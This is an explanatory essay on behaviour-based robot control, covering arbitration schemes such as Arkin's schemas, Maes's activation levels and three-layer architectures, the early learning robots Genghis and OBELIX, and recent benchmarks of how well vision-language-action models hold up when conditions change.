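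Arkin knew about standstills and proposed several remedies. One was a noise schema, which adds a small random arrow for long enough to move a robot whose other arrows cancel out. This helps if an obstacle stands between the robot and its goal, because a step to the side can let the robot go around. It doesn't help the box-pushing robot, which will stop 60 centimetres short of the box whichever side it approaches from.

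Another remedy lets behaviours communicate. In Arkin's example, an obstacle completely blocks a sidewalk, and the robot stops because one schema keeps it on the path while another keeps it away from the obstacle. The path schema detects that the robot has stopped and weakens its own pull, so the robot can leave the sidewalk, go around the obstacle and return. In an indoor hall, weakening the path schema would send the robot into a wall, so the schema never weakens there, and the robot stops and requests another route from a planner. When the program activates the schema, it must therefore already have information about whether the robot can safely leave the path.

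Arkin tested five schemas on HARV, a wheeled robot with ultrasonic sensors. It followed halls, moved between obstacles outdoors and tracked a moving object. Arkin had to choose the settings with some care to get it through an ordinary doorway. An approach angle of 45 degrees, a gain of 1.3 for moving ahead and 0.7 for avoiding obstacles, and a repulsion range of 2.5 feet worked well. Arkin nevertheless concluded that simple addition worked quite well, and expected the robot would seldom need to replan. A standstill can even be useful. When HARV reached a closed door at the end of a hall, it rocked back and forth until somebody opened the door, then carried on.

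### Activation levels

Maes (1989), in *How to Do the Right Thing*, proposed a method in which priorities change while the robot runs. The designer describes each behaviour as a module, with the conditions it needs and the effects it has, much like Shakey's action descriptions. Each module has an activation level, a number that measures how relevant it currently is. The current situation raises the levels of modules whose conditions hold, and the robot's goals raise the levels of modules that would achieve them. Modules also raise or lower each other's levels, depending on whether one module's effects help or hinder another. A module can take control if all its conditions hold and its level is high enough.

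A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works for the box. Suppose the goal of getting the box to the wall gives push 6 points, and the goal of keeping clear of obstacles gives avoid 4. A module gets another 3 points if its condition holds. While the box is out of sight, push can't run, but it passes activation to a module that searches for boxes, because finding one would supply the missing condition. The robot therefore searches first and pushes afterwards without anyone having written that sequence, which is an advantage over a fixed ranking.

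Once the box is half a metre ahead, push has 9 points and avoid has 7, so the robot pushes. If somebody steps in from the side, avoid stays at 7 because the condition "something is close" was already true, so the robot keeps pushing. If the engineer swaps the two goal weights, avoid wins 9 to 7 and the robot never touches the box. The engineer no longer has to set a priority for every pair of behaviours, but still has to choose the weights and find a condition that distinguishes people from boxes.

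Brooks modelled a variant of this idea on animal hormones and used it on Attila, a six-legged robot with 150 sensors and 23 actuators. Any part of the program could raise a variable such as "panic" or "drowsiness", on a scale from 0 to 15, and by default the value fell by one unit every twelve seconds. These variables influenced the activation levels, so the robot's recent experience affected how it responded. For example, after walking over rough ground, it was much more likely to become "fearful" when something touched its whiskers.

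Such a system could handle the box badly too. If every bump raised panic by 6, touching the box would make the robot more inclined to avoid obstacles for the next 72 seconds. Brooks thought the number of these variables had to stay fairly small, or their interactions would become unwieldy. He expected higher-level behaviours to need other methods of arbitration. When he wrote this, Attila had behaviours only for walking and low-level survival.

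In *An Evaluation of Maes's Bottom-Up Mechanism for Behavior Selection*, Tyrrell (1994) tested Maes's method in a simulation of the choices an animal faces in the wild, found several deficiencies, and traced them to how the mechanism computes. Bryson later used the same simulation in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* and reported that a hierarchical system outperformed fully parallel ones. These results are fairly good evidence against relying on activation levels alone when a robot has many conflicting goals, although neither test involved a physical robot.

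### What the builders reported

Maes and Brooks wrote in *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors* (1990) that wiring the coordination of behaviours in advance becomes too difficult or impractical for more complicated robots, so they ran an experiment in which a six-legged robot learned to coordinate its leg movements. In 1992, Brooks wrote that engineers still had to program each new behaviour by hand.

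Erann Gat, a researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, credited subsumption with early success in getting robots to move around quickly without collisions. Its high point was Herbert, a robot that looked for soda cans in an office and brought them back. Gat considered Herbert's abilities impressive but found no record of it ever completing the whole task flawlessly, and wrote that no later subsumption robot had matched it. Gat thought one possible cause of this "capability ceiling" was that subsumption has no mechanism for managing complexity.

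All of this evidence is testimony from practitioners, and none of it measures how programming effort grows as a robot gains behaviours. Some of them also had a stake in the question, since Maes and Brooks were introducing a learning algorithm and Gat had developed a competing architecture. Brooks's remarks about the limits of his own methods are more persuasive because he was criticising his own work. Herbert is an ambiguous case, because it used a vision system to find its cans, and Gat acknowledged that it was much more ambitious than the reliable robots that followed. The reports show that experienced engineers in more than one laboratory had trouble coordinating behaviours on working robots, but not that programming by hand had reached its limit. Several groups soon found better ways to program robots by hand.

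### Adding a sequencer and a planner

Tooth, completed in 1989, was one of the more reliable robots. It searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. Its higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of overriding their results. Tooth and a similar outdoor robot, Rocky III, ran many dozens of trials without failing, but giving either one a new task required rewriting its program.

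According to Gat, at least three groups then arrived more or less independently at much the same solution. They divided the program into three parts that run at the same time. The controller contains simple behaviours that link sensors to motors and store almost nothing. The sequencer keeps track of what has happened so far and selects which behaviours the controller should run. The deliberator performs slow computations, such as planning a route. Researchers call this a three-layer architecture, though its layers are divided quite differently from Brooks's.

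For the box, the sequencer could run avoid during the approach, then switch to push once the robot is in position. The two behaviours would no longer compete for the motors because they would not run together. But the sequencer would need a version of push that still detects people. Gat also wanted behaviours to detect their own failures, since engineers can't build ones that never fail. If the wheels stall because the box is stuck, push reports this, and the sequencer can back the robot away or request another route from the deliberator.

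Gat's main example was Alfred, a cylindrical robot with twelve sonars that competed in a 1993 contest. Its avoidance behaviour turned it away from obstacles on the left or right. If an obstacle was straight ahead, the controller had no basis for choosing a side, so the sequencer chose. In one event, robots had to work out where they were in a maze, find a coffeepot and deliver it. Only Alfred finished. One person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days, and the basic behaviours took fewer than 200 lines.

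This is strong evidence that good organisation can make hand-written behaviours manageable, at least for a task whose structure the programmer knows. Alfred had a complete and accurate map of the maze, and because it could not detect a coffeepot, somebody had to tell it when one was near. The parts were also not perfectly separated. Gat would have preferred to put the response to collisions in the sequencer, but by the time Alfred detected a collision, stress had built up in its drive mechanism, so the controller had to back the robot up immediately. Gat also acknowledged that the architecture largely ignored learning.

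### Bryson's separate arbitration module

Bryson wanted to keep designing by hand but give learning a definite place. In her method, behaviour-oriented design, each behaviour module contains the code to perform its task and detect when it can act. Whether it *should* act depends on information about the rest of the robot that the module lacks, so a separate arbitration module contains the priorities for each context. This lets one engineer write the push behaviour without considering what else the robot might do near a box, while another sets the priorities without knowing how push finds one.

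Learning takes place inside modules that the engineer designs for it. Bryson (2000), in *Learning in Behavior-Based AI*, gives examples ranging from a brief memory for interpreting unclear sensor readings to a long-term memory for navigation. On her sixteen-sided robot, additional modules learned a map by recording landmarks and the directions the robot took there. Bryson expected separate modules to work better than having a single learning system develop all of a robot's action selection, because each module has to learn only one kind of thing, in a form that suits it. The developer still set some numbers, including how much weight to give an obstacle to the side compared with one straight ahead.

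In the box example, the push module might learn that a particular box drifts to the left and steer to correct for it. But if the engineer had given avoid priority over push in the arbitration module, the robot would never touch the box, and the push module would have nothing to learn from. Bryson noted that a robot could also learn new plans or new behaviours, but she had not been exploring either.

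## What the first learning robots learned, and what stayed fixed

Around 1990, two groups had robots learn part of their control and fixed the rest by hand. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Maes and Brooks wrote a robot's behaviours by hand and had it learn when to activate them. At IBM, Mahadevan and Connell did roughly the reverse. They decided when each behaviour should be active, and their robot learned what to do during each one.

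### Genghis: when to move each leg

Genghis was a small six-legged walking robot. Brooks had already programmed it by hand to walk over rough ground, so the experiment tested whether it could learn to coordinate its legs itself. Maes and Brooks designed 12 swing behaviours, two for each leg. One lifted the leg, moved it forward and put it down, and the other did the same but moved the leg backward. A separate behaviour, which did not learn, adjusted all the legs slightly to keep the body balanced.

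Whether a swing behaviour could start depended on six binary conditions, which recorded whether each leg was off the ground. A behaviour could require each leg to be up, require it to be down, or ignore it. That gives $3^6$, or 729, possible lists of conditions for one behaviour, and a search space of $12 \times 3^6 = 8{,}748$ for all twelve.

The space is this small only because each behaviour searches for its own list. A program that compared complete sets of twelve lists would have to choose among $729^{12}$, about $2 \times 10^{34}$. But each behaviour learns while the others are still changing, so its early evidence may be about leg movements that the robot no longer makes.

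Genghis learned from two yes-or-no signals. A trailing wheel gave positive feedback when the robot moved forward, and switches under the front and back of its belly gave negative feedback when its body touched the floor. Both signals went to every behaviour at once, and neither indicated which leg was responsible. Often no single leg was responsible, because Genghis could safely lift any one leg while the other five were down and fell only when it lifted the wrong legs together.

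For each behaviour, the program counted how often a signal arrived while the behaviour was active and while it was not. It then calculated a correlation:

$$\text{corr} = \frac{jm - kl}{\sqrt{(j+k)(l+m)(j+l)(k+m)}}$$

Here $j$ and $k$ are the numbers of moments with the signal when the behaviour was active and inactive, respectively, and $l$ and $m$ are the corresponding counts for moments without the signal. The correlation lies between $-1$ and 1. A behaviour's *relevance* is its correlation with positive feedback minus its correlation with negative feedback, and the program activated behaviours with higher relevance more often.

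A relevant behaviour can still make the robot fall in some circumstances, so the program also calculated a *reliability*, which measures how consistent the feedback is:

$$\text{reliability} = \min\big(\max(p,\,1-p),\ \max(n,\,1-n)\big)$$

In this formula, $p$ is the share of the behaviour's activations that bring positive feedback, and $n$ is the share that bring negative feedback. A behaviour that makes the robot fall every time is perfectly reliable in this sense, because its result is predictable. The relevance measure keeps such a behaviour out of use. Low reliability means the result depends on something the behaviour's conditions do not yet include.

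Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program has recorded 100 moments, and that the forward swing of the left middle leg was active in 40 of them. The robot moved forward in 27 of those 40 and hit the floor in 12. In the other 60 moments, it moved forward 20 times and hit the floor 18 times. The correlation with positive feedback is 0.34. The correlation with negative feedback is zero, because the robot hit the floor 30% of the time whether or not the swing was active. The relevance is therefore 0.34, and the reliability is the smaller of 0.675 and 0.70.

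Since a reliability of 0.675 is too low, the program picks one of the six conditions to monitor, for example whether the left front leg is up. Over the next 40 activations, that leg is up 15 times, and the robot falls 12 times, always with the leg up. The correlation between the raised leg and the falls is 0.85, so the program adds the condition that the left front leg must be down. In the 25 activations that met this condition, the robot moved forward 24 times and never fell, so the reliability rises to 0.96. If the correlation had been weak, the program would have stopped monitoring that leg and picked another condition. It continues until the behaviour is reliable enough. Old counts gradually lose weight, so recent experience matters most.

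In the trial on the real robot, only the six forward-swing behaviours learned, which cut the search space to 4,374. Genghis learned to walk in about ten minutes when every behaviour checked the legs in the same fixed order, and in about 1 minute 45 seconds when each behaviour checked nearby legs first. It learned a tripod gait, in which the front and back legs on one side swing together with the middle leg on the other side while the remaining three hold the body up. Most behaviours had learned to start only when the neighbouring legs were down. Some had learned less than that, which was enough because a leg can swing at any time if its neighbours already wait for it.

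Maes and Brooks tested all twelve swing behaviours only in simulation, so the figure of 8,748 and the walking times belong to different experiments. The backward swings made the problem harder because they were reliable, never causing a fall, but did not move the robot forward. The program gave them low relevance and almost stopped activating them.

In *An Architecture for Behavior-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Konidaris and Hayes (2005) called the results impressive but thought it unclear how far the method generalises. One reason for doubt is that the method connects a signal only with what the robot is doing when the signal arrives. This suits walking, where a bad step leads to a fall within moments. But a delivery robot that takes a wrong turn may not lose points until several minutes later, after a dozen other behaviours have been active.

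### OBELIX: what to do inside each behaviour

Mahadevan and Connell used Q-learning, which can pass a reward back to earlier actions. Their robot, OBELIX, had three wheels, measured 12 inches across and pushed empty cartons around a cluttered laboratory. It sent its sensor readings by radio to a workstation, which sent back one of five actions: drive forward, or turn on the spot by 22 or 45 degrees to the left or right.

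Each of the robot's eight sonars gave two readings, one for an object 9 to 18 inches away and one for an object 18 to 30 inches away. An infrared detector came on when something was right against the front of the robot, and a final reading came on when the drive motor drew so much current that the robot was probably stuck. These 18 on-or-off readings give 262,144 possible states, as many as the hospital robot had in the earlier example.

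The designers split the task into three behaviours and wrote a separate reward for each:

| Behaviour | When it is active | Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a box | Always | +3 for driving forward and getting a near echo from the central front sonars | −1 if there is no such echo |
| Push the box | While something touches the front, and for 5 steps afterwards | +1 for driving forward and staying in contact | −3 for losing contact |
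| Get unstuck | While the robot is stuck, and for 5 steps afterwards | +1 for being able to drive forward again | −3 for staying stuck |

Getting unstuck had priority over pushing, which had priority over finding. The five extra steps gave the robot a short memory. Boxes tend to rotate when a robot pushes them off-centre. Without the extra steps, the pushing behaviour would switch off as soon as the box slipped away, before the robot could try to recover it.

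Each behaviour had its own Q-learning estimates. The robot chose the action with the highest estimate 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. With five actions, a full table for one behaviour has about 1.3 million entries. A learning run lasted 2,000 steps, so updating one entry per step would cover at most 0.15% of the table. OBELIX therefore had to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones, and Mahadevan and Connell compared two ways of doing this.

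The first measures how different two states $x$ and $y$ are by counting the readings that differ, with more weight on the important ones:

$$d(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\,|x_i - y_i|$$

The program compared states using a weighted Hamming distance. It first combined neighbouring sonar readings, which reduced the 18 bits to 9. It then gave a weight of 5 to the touch and stuck readings, 2 to the near sonar readings and 1 to the rest. Whenever it updated an estimate, it also updated the estimates for the same action in all states at a distance of 2 or less. Two states therefore share experience if they differ only in one near reading or in two far readings. A state in which the robot is touching something never shares experience with one in which it isn't, because the difference in the touch reading alone adds 5 to the distance.

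The second method, statistical clustering, groups states partly by what the robot has learned about them. For each action, the program keeps a set of clusters. A cluster stores the probability that each reading is "yes" among its members, together with one estimate of the action's value. A new experience joins a cluster if its readings fit those probabilities well enough and its value is close to the cluster's. Otherwise it starts a new cluster. The program also merges clusters that have become similar. To evaluate an action $a$ in state $x$, it averages over the clusters for that action:

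$$Q(x,a) = \frac{\sum_c P(x \in c)\,Q_c}{\sum_c P(x \in c)}$$

Here $Q_c$ is the value stored with cluster $c$, and $P(x \in c)$ is how well the state matches it. If a state matches one cluster with probability 0.6 and another with 0.2, and their values are 2 and $-1$, the estimate is $(1.2 - 0.2)/0.8$, or 1.25. Clustering avoids storing every state, and it can keep two similar sensor patterns apart if an action works well in one and badly in the other. But the designers had to tune several thresholds by hand to get sensible clusters, and the program could never split a cluster it had formed by mistake.

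### How OBELIX compared with hand-written code

Mahadevan and Connell also ran OBELIX with a program they had written by hand, and with one that chose every action at random. At finding boxes, both learning methods improved steadily and did much better than random choice, but the hand-written program did better still. With clustering, the finder's average reward at the end of the run was 0.16, or 29% on a scale where $-1$ is 0% and 3 is 100%. No robot could come near 100%, because it can't drive up to a new object at every step. Across all three behaviours, the learned versions ended up close to the hand-written ones and sometimes ahead. The hand-written program was at a slight disadvantage, because the robot also took a random action 10% of the time when running it.

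Random choice worked well for getting unstuck but did badly otherwise. Four of the five actions are turns, so a robot that keeps turning at random against a wall will soon face an open direction. OBELIX easily learned to turn when it was stuck, but it had trouble learning which way to turn and how far. A good score at getting unstuck is therefore weak evidence of learning. The finding task is a better test because random choice did badly at it.

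The second comparison was between three separate behaviours and a single one that controlled the robot all the time. The single behaviour got 1 point whenever the robot pushed a box and 0 otherwise. With clustering, the robot spent 72 of 2,000 steps pushing a box when it used separate behaviours and 35 when it used the single one. With the Hamming distance, the figures were 65 and 27.

Mahadevan and Connell (1991), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture*, attributed slow learning to infrequent rewards. In Q-learning, all the estimates in the table start at zero, and a reward of zero leaves them there, so the single behaviour learns nothing until the robot happens to push a box. Then the basic update passes the reward back only one action at a time. A robot that must turn twice and drive forward three times to reach a box needs several successes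 before the first turn looks better than the alternatives. The separate finding behaviour, by contrast, gets 3 points as soon as the robot approaches something.

The result supports dividing up the task but does not isolate the effect of doing so. The version with three behaviours also had penalties, a reward for approaching objects, a fixed order of priority and the five-step memory, any of which might account for part of the difference. The comparison is better understood as a test of everything the designers knew about box pushing. The published table gives one number for each combination and no measure of how much runs varied. The 72 steps are only 3.6% of the run, a low figure that Mahadevan and Connell attributed partly to the difficulty of detecting boxes with sonar. *Automatic programming of behavior-based robots using reinforcement learning* (1992), a journal article on the same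 robot, added data from a simulator and also found that dividing the task into simpler ones speeds up learning.

### What each robot could change

The two experiments fit together neatly, because each group fixed most of what the other group's robot learned:

| Part of the program | Genghis | OBELIX |
|---|---|---|
| Basic movements | Fixed: the swing of each leg | Fixed: one forward movement and four turns |
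| Choice of action within a behaviour | Fixed | Learned |
| Conditions for activating a behaviour | Learned, using six leg readings | Fixed |
| Coordination between behaviours | Learned, through those conditions | Fixed order of priority |
| Which states count as similar | Not needed | Hand-set distances, or clusters learned with hand-set thresholds |
| Feedback or reward | Fixed | Fixed |
| Learning formula and its constants | Fixed | Fixed |

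Genghis could learn that its left middle leg should stay down while the left front leg is up. It could not learn a different way of swinging the leg, or make the swing depend on the slope of the floor, because slope was not among its six conditions. It could also learn only rules in which every listed condition had to hold, so it could not learn one such as "swing if either the front leg or the back leg is down."

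OBELIX could learn to turn left when a box slipped to the left, but it could not decide to chase a lost box for ten steps instead of five, or that a box in an awkward corner was not worth pushing. Those choices depended on the activation conditions and the order of priority, which its designers had fixed. Mahadevan and Connell hoped that a later robot would learn the priorities and the actions at the same time.

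Neither robot could change its feedback, just as the hospital robot could not change its score. If OBELIX's designers had swapped the reward and the penalty for pushing, the robot would have learned to get rid of boxes.

It is less clear how much work learning saved. Mahadevan and Connell argued that writing a reward is often much easier than programming the task, which is plausible when the task is pushing a box that keeps rotating. But they also had to write the activation conditions, choose the priority order, combine the sonar readings and set the weights or thresholds. In their experiments they measured rewards and pushing steps but not programming time.

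### Four kinds of robot learning

In *Real Robots, Real Learning Problems*, Brooks and Mataric (1993) divided robot learning into four types, according to how much structure is built in and what kind of information the robot learns. Brooks had made a similar division in 1991, listing four things a behaviour-based robot might learn: the calibration of its sensors and motors, representations of the world, the way its behaviours should interact, and new behaviours.

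Calibration usually leaves the least to learn, because the designer already knows the form of the answer and lacks only some numbers. Paul Viola, also at MIT, built a camera head that kept its view steady as it moved. A gyroscope gave a fast estimate of the movement, and a slower visual system detected the remaining error and corrected the gyroscope's channel. Viola had already decided what the head should respond to, so it only had to learn how strongly to respond.

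A robot that learns about the world has to store facts that its designer could not have known. Mataric's robot Toto wandered around offices, followed walls and recorded landmarks such as corridors. Each landmark got its own small behaviour, which became active when the robot was nearby and kept a list of the landmarks that had previously come next. To send Toto somewhere, a person activated the behaviour for the destination. The activation then spread from landmark to landmark back to the robot's position and indicated which way to go. Toto learned the layout of the building by itself, but as Konidaris and Hayes noted, it had no drives of its own, so its goals had to come from outside.

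Genghis is an example of the third type, since its behaviours already existed and it learned when to run them. Brooks acknowledged in 1991 that his laboratory had managed the first three types but not the fourth, and that an attempt to produce new behaviours by simulated evolution had failed.

OBELIX is a borderline case. Mahadevan and Connell described it as learning new behaviours, and it did in the sense that nobody wrote its pushing routine. Brooks and Mataric set a higher standard, under which a robot had to acquire the behaviour through its own sensors and motors and also label it, so that it could later recognise the behaviour and use it as a unit. OBELIX never had to discover that pushing was a separate skill. Its designers had named the three behaviours, specified when each one applied and written a reward for each, so the robot learned only how to perform them. By the stricter standard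 it did not learn a new behaviour, and it is hard to find a robot of the period that did.

Brooks and Mataric concluded that a robot working in the real world would need many learning methods at once, some of them overlapping. This seems right for the tasks described here, because Toto could not have built its map with the statistics Genghis used to learn to walk, and a map would not have helped OBELIX keep a box straight.

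### The case for building structure in

In *The Role of Learning in Autonomous Robots*, Brooks (1991) argued against making robots learn from nothing. Researchers had often posed the problem as learning which action to take in each perceived state, with no previous knowledge. This is very difficult for a real robot, and unnecessary because its engineers already know a lot about it. The designers of OBELIX knew that touching a box and facing an empty floor call for different actions. They could express this with a single weight of 5, but the robot would have needed many trials to learn it.

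Trials on a physical robot take time and risk breaking it. If OBELIX took one action per second, it would need 15 days nonstop to try every action once in each of its 262,144 states, and Q-learning needs more than one try of each to converge. Konidaris and Hayes pointed out that a robot will probably break down if it runs continuously for more than a few hours. Kaelbling had earlier used reinforcement learning on a mobile robot that moved towards a bright light, but its state consisted of only 4 bits, which gives 16 states that a robot can visit many times in an afternoon.

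Genghis provides the clearest evidence that structure helps. Both versions of the trial used the same robot, feedback and behaviours, and differed only in the order in which each behaviour checked the other legs. Checking the nearby legs first made learning almost six times as fast. Maes and Brooks used the fact that legs close together are more likely to affect each other, and left the robot to learn which legs to wait for. The comparison involves only one robot and one gait, but its two versions differed in far fewer ways than OBELIX's single and separate behaviours did.

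Engineers can also put structure into the reward. Mataric later worked with robots that collected pucks and took them home. A robot rewarded only when it arrives home may wander for a long time before it learns anything. She proposed also penalising a robot holding a puck for staying near where it had found it, which encourages the robot to leave, and one way to do that is to head home. Such signals can speed up learning considerably, even if they are occasionally wrong.

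By 1995, Kaelbling had come to a similar view about learning in general. In *Doing for robots what nature did for us*, a later talk at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, she recalled writing that a big pile of circuitry could not learn to be an intelligent agent. Designers would have to provide "lots of structure and many small circumscribed learning problems". OBELIX's three behaviours fit that description well.

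The main argument against building in structure is that the designer can choose the wrong structure. A complete table of states is slow to fill, but it contains every distinction the sensors can make, and with unlimited time and suitable rewards a robot could find the best action for each state. When a designer combines two sonar readings to save time, the robot can no longer respond differently to them, and it can't learn that it should, because the difference is lost before learning begins. Designing the structure also takes work. Konidaris and Hayes observed that Mataric's hand-designed states, actions and rewards made learning feasible but required significant effort and significantly reduced flexibility, and that OBELIX needed hand-chosen states and clustering even with only 18 bits.

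They tried to reduce this burden by having the robot learn part of the structure itself. Their robot, Dangerous Beans, first built a map of landmarks much like Toto's, then used places on the map, rather than raw sensor readings, as the states for reinforcement learning. The map gave it only a few states, all relevant to getting around. Because computing is much faster than moving, the program kept updating its estimates for every place while the robot drove to the next one. In three artificial arenas, the robot had to find a puck that stood for food, explore, and return home. It learned and adapted to changes faster than a version that used ordinary Q-learning and one that made random decisions.

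The robot Dangerous Beans learned its states but not its drives. Konidaris and Hayes thought reward should come from internal drives, such as hunger, which engineers could design or evolution could produce. In either case, they wrote, the drives would be basic to the robot, and its reinforcement learning could not modify them.

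## How far learning has closed the gap

OBELIX's designers reduced its world to 18 on-or-off readings. Many current robots run neural networks that take in camera pictures, a written instruction such as "fold the towel" and the positions of the robot's joints, and produce the next movements of its arm. Researchers call these networks *vision-language-action models*. Nobody writes down when the arm should grasp or how far it should turn. Instead, people steer the robot through a task many times by remote control, and engineers adjust the network until it reproduces the operators' movements. In its simplest form, this method chooses the network's settings $\theta$ to maximise

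$$\sum_{(o,a)\in D}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o)$$

Here $D$ is the set of recorded demonstrations, $o$ is what the robot sensed at one moment, $a$ is what the operator made it do, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid o)$ is the probability the policy gives to that action. The sum includes only recorded moments, so engineers have to make sure the recordings include situations similar to those the robot will meet. Learning has moved much of the coverage problem from the rules to the data. It has probably also made the problem smaller, since a network can often handle objects and arrangements that nobody demonstrated.

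### Inside and outside the training data

A policy *interpolates* when it handles a new situation that lies among its training cases. If operators demonstrated a grasp with the parcel 10, 20 and 30 centimetres from the arm, a parcel at 24 centimetres calls for interpolation. A situation is *out of distribution* if it is unlike the training data, for example because a cleaner has knocked the camera sideways. A plain network still produces a movement in such a situation, whereas a rule-based program can give a warning when no rule applies.

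Coverage is then a weighted average of two success rates:

$$C = (1-q)\,C_{\text{in}} + q\,C_{\text{out}}$$

$C_{\text{in}}$ is the success rate in familiar situations, $C_{\text{out}}$ is the rate in unfamiliar ones, and $q$ is the share of situations that are unfamiliar. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time in familiar situations and 40% in unfamiliar ones has a coverage of 87.5% if one situation in twenty is unfamiliar. If the hospital renovates the ward and half of the situations become unfamiliar, coverage drops to 65%, even though the robot hasn't changed. Researchers can estimate the two success rates in a laboratory, but $q$ depends on where the robot works.

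### Tests on physical robots

In *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test station for about 1,050 dollars, with a small robot arm inside a photographer's light box. They recorded 50 demonstrations of each of ten tasks and trained seven policies on all 500. The best was π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, which succeeded in 54% of runs under the training conditions. For eight of the tasks, they then changed the colour or shape of the objects, or how many times the robot had to perform an action. π0.5's success rate on those eight tasks fell from 55% to 35%. Each of these two figures comes from only 40 runs, so luck may explain part of the drop.

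The average also hides a difference between two kinds of task. Five of the eight involved moving or folding things, and three involved counting. These are the successful runs for the three strongest policies:

| Policy | Moving and folding, familiar | Moving and folding, changed | Counting, familiar | Counting, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 8 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| π0 | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 3 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
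| π0.5 | 17 of 25 | 12 of 25 | 5 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

New colours and shapes did little harm to the first two policies. This is a gain over hand-written conditions, since a rule that tested for a red plate would have failed on a yellow one. Counting went badly even in familiar conditions. In the demonstrations, the arm lifted a bowl once or three times, and the tests required two, four or five lifts. π0.5 failed all five tests. It did not help that two lies between one and three, because the policies lost track of how many times they had already acted. A bowl on the table looks the same after one lift as after two, so this is probably the same perceptual aliasing that affected Bryson's patrol robot. Whether a policy can interpolate depends on what it can tell apart, so it may not be able to use the fact that two numbers are close.

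Developers' own tests show drops of a similar size. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) gives a success rate of 67% for folding a towel with the robot and workspace used to collect the training data, and 43% when the robot, workspace or object placement differed. In *WLA³* (2026), a new model averaged 81.9% on six tasks with changed placement, lighting and background, 15.7 points above π0.5. Both models had learned from the same demonstrations, but comparisons developers run on their own models deserve some caution.

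The most careful of these studies is the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025). The team trained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 of the institute's own tasks. It then trained these broad policies further on single tasks and compared them with policies trained only on the one task. It ran 1,800 trials on real robots, blind and in random order, and many more in simulation. Of 16 simulated tasks included in the broad training, the broad policy was clearly better on 3 under normal conditions and on 10 under changed ones. Broad training therefore helps most when conditions change, but changed conditions still lowered success on most tasks, even for the broad policies.

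The team made its tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, so the ranking of the policies is more informative than the rates themselves. Policies could also fail under familiar conditions. When the task was to turn a cup upside down, the broadly trained policy left the robot standing still in 89 of 200 simulated runs under normal conditions, but it did not do this under changed conditions.

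Physical Intelligence ran a harder test in *π0.5* (2025), with all the experiments in surroundings absent from the training data and the final ones in three real homes. The company has since presented a successor in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), so the results for π0.5 no longer describe its newest model.

### Which changes do the most damage

Simulation lets researchers change one thing at a time and repeat a task thousands of times. Many of them use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks with written instructions. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models on LIBERO tasks with seven kinds of change. The success rates of two of the models, in percent, show the general pattern:

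| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Layout of objects | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| Noise in the picture | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2 | 6.6 |

Adding objects to the scene made little difference to several models, but moving the target object made a large difference. Fei and colleagues concluded that these models had partly memorised where things were. Memorisation also fits the results for changes to the camera and the starting pose, since both alter how the picture relates to the movement the arm has to make.

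A further experiment made the good result for wording less reassuring. OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well on one group of tasks when the instruction was blanked out. When Fei and colleagues then changed the instruction from picking up alphabet soup to picking up tomato sauce, success fell nearly to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes the same failure in a newer policy, which reverted to the trained task when the instruction named a different one. In LIBERO, a policy can usually infer the task from the scene, so it can score well in training without making much use of the instruction.

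*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 93,800 runs of seven models under 22 kinds of change, each at three strengths. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of runs without changes and 40% to 63% of runs with them. Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most, to about a third of its normal rate on average. A model's normal success rate was a poor predictor of its success under changes. For example, CogACT and AVA-VLA succeeded in 94% and 95% of normal runs, but in 58% and 50% of changed ones.

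Adding a distracting instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT to less than 1% of its normal success, while several other models kept more than 60%. This seems to conflict with the idea that OpenVLA-OFT ignores language, because extra words would not affect a policy that ignored language entirely. Unfamiliar text may disrupt the network even though the network makes little use of familiar text. The two studies may also have tested differently trained versions of the model.

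The range of 40% to 63% is not a forecast for a real workplace, because Chen and colleagues gave all 22 changes equal weight. Ten of the changes affected the camera picture and only two affected the objects in the scene, and no real robot meets them in exactly those proportions. Success is still low on more varied household tasks. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) examines the winning entry in a contest of 50 simulated chores, and relies on a partial-credit score because complete successes were too rare.

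### Adding the missing cases to the data

Engineers can respond to an out-of-distribution failure by collecting training data from the unfamiliar situation. *MemoryVLA++* (2026) measures how much this helps. Without any training on LIBERO-Plus's changed conditions, the model succeeded in 73.1% of the changed tasks. Adding data from those conditions to the training raised the rate to 82.7%. The paper's reported margins over OpenVLA-OFT imply that OpenVLA-OFT's rate rose from 67.9% to 79.6%.

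These are large gains, but someone had to think of moving the camera before that change could be included in the data. The higher score mainly shows that the changed conditions had become familiar. It gives little evidence of how the policy would handle a change that nobody put into the data, such as a worn gripper finger. Other scores on this test must also be read according to whether the policy trained on similar changes. *JevVLA* (2026), for example, reports 80.2% over 10,030 changed tasks, with the arm's starting pose still the weakest category at 65.6%.

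Collecting data is still easier than writing rules. A rule-writer has to foresee that the camera might be moved and work out how the arm should respond, while a data collector only has to include examples of the moved camera and let training work out the response. In simulation, a program can generate thousands of camera positions with little effort. On a physical robot, somebody has to demonstrate the tasks, which is how the Toyota team's training data came to fill 1,700 hours.

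A better sensor can help as much as more data. OpenVLA-OFT normally uses one camera on the robot's wrist and another that covers the whole scene. A version with only the scene camera succeeded in 16.8% of the tasks with a changed viewpoint, compared with 59.7% for the version with both. The wrist camera moves with the hand, so its view of a nearby object stays much the same when the scene camera shifts.

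### What engineers still write by hand

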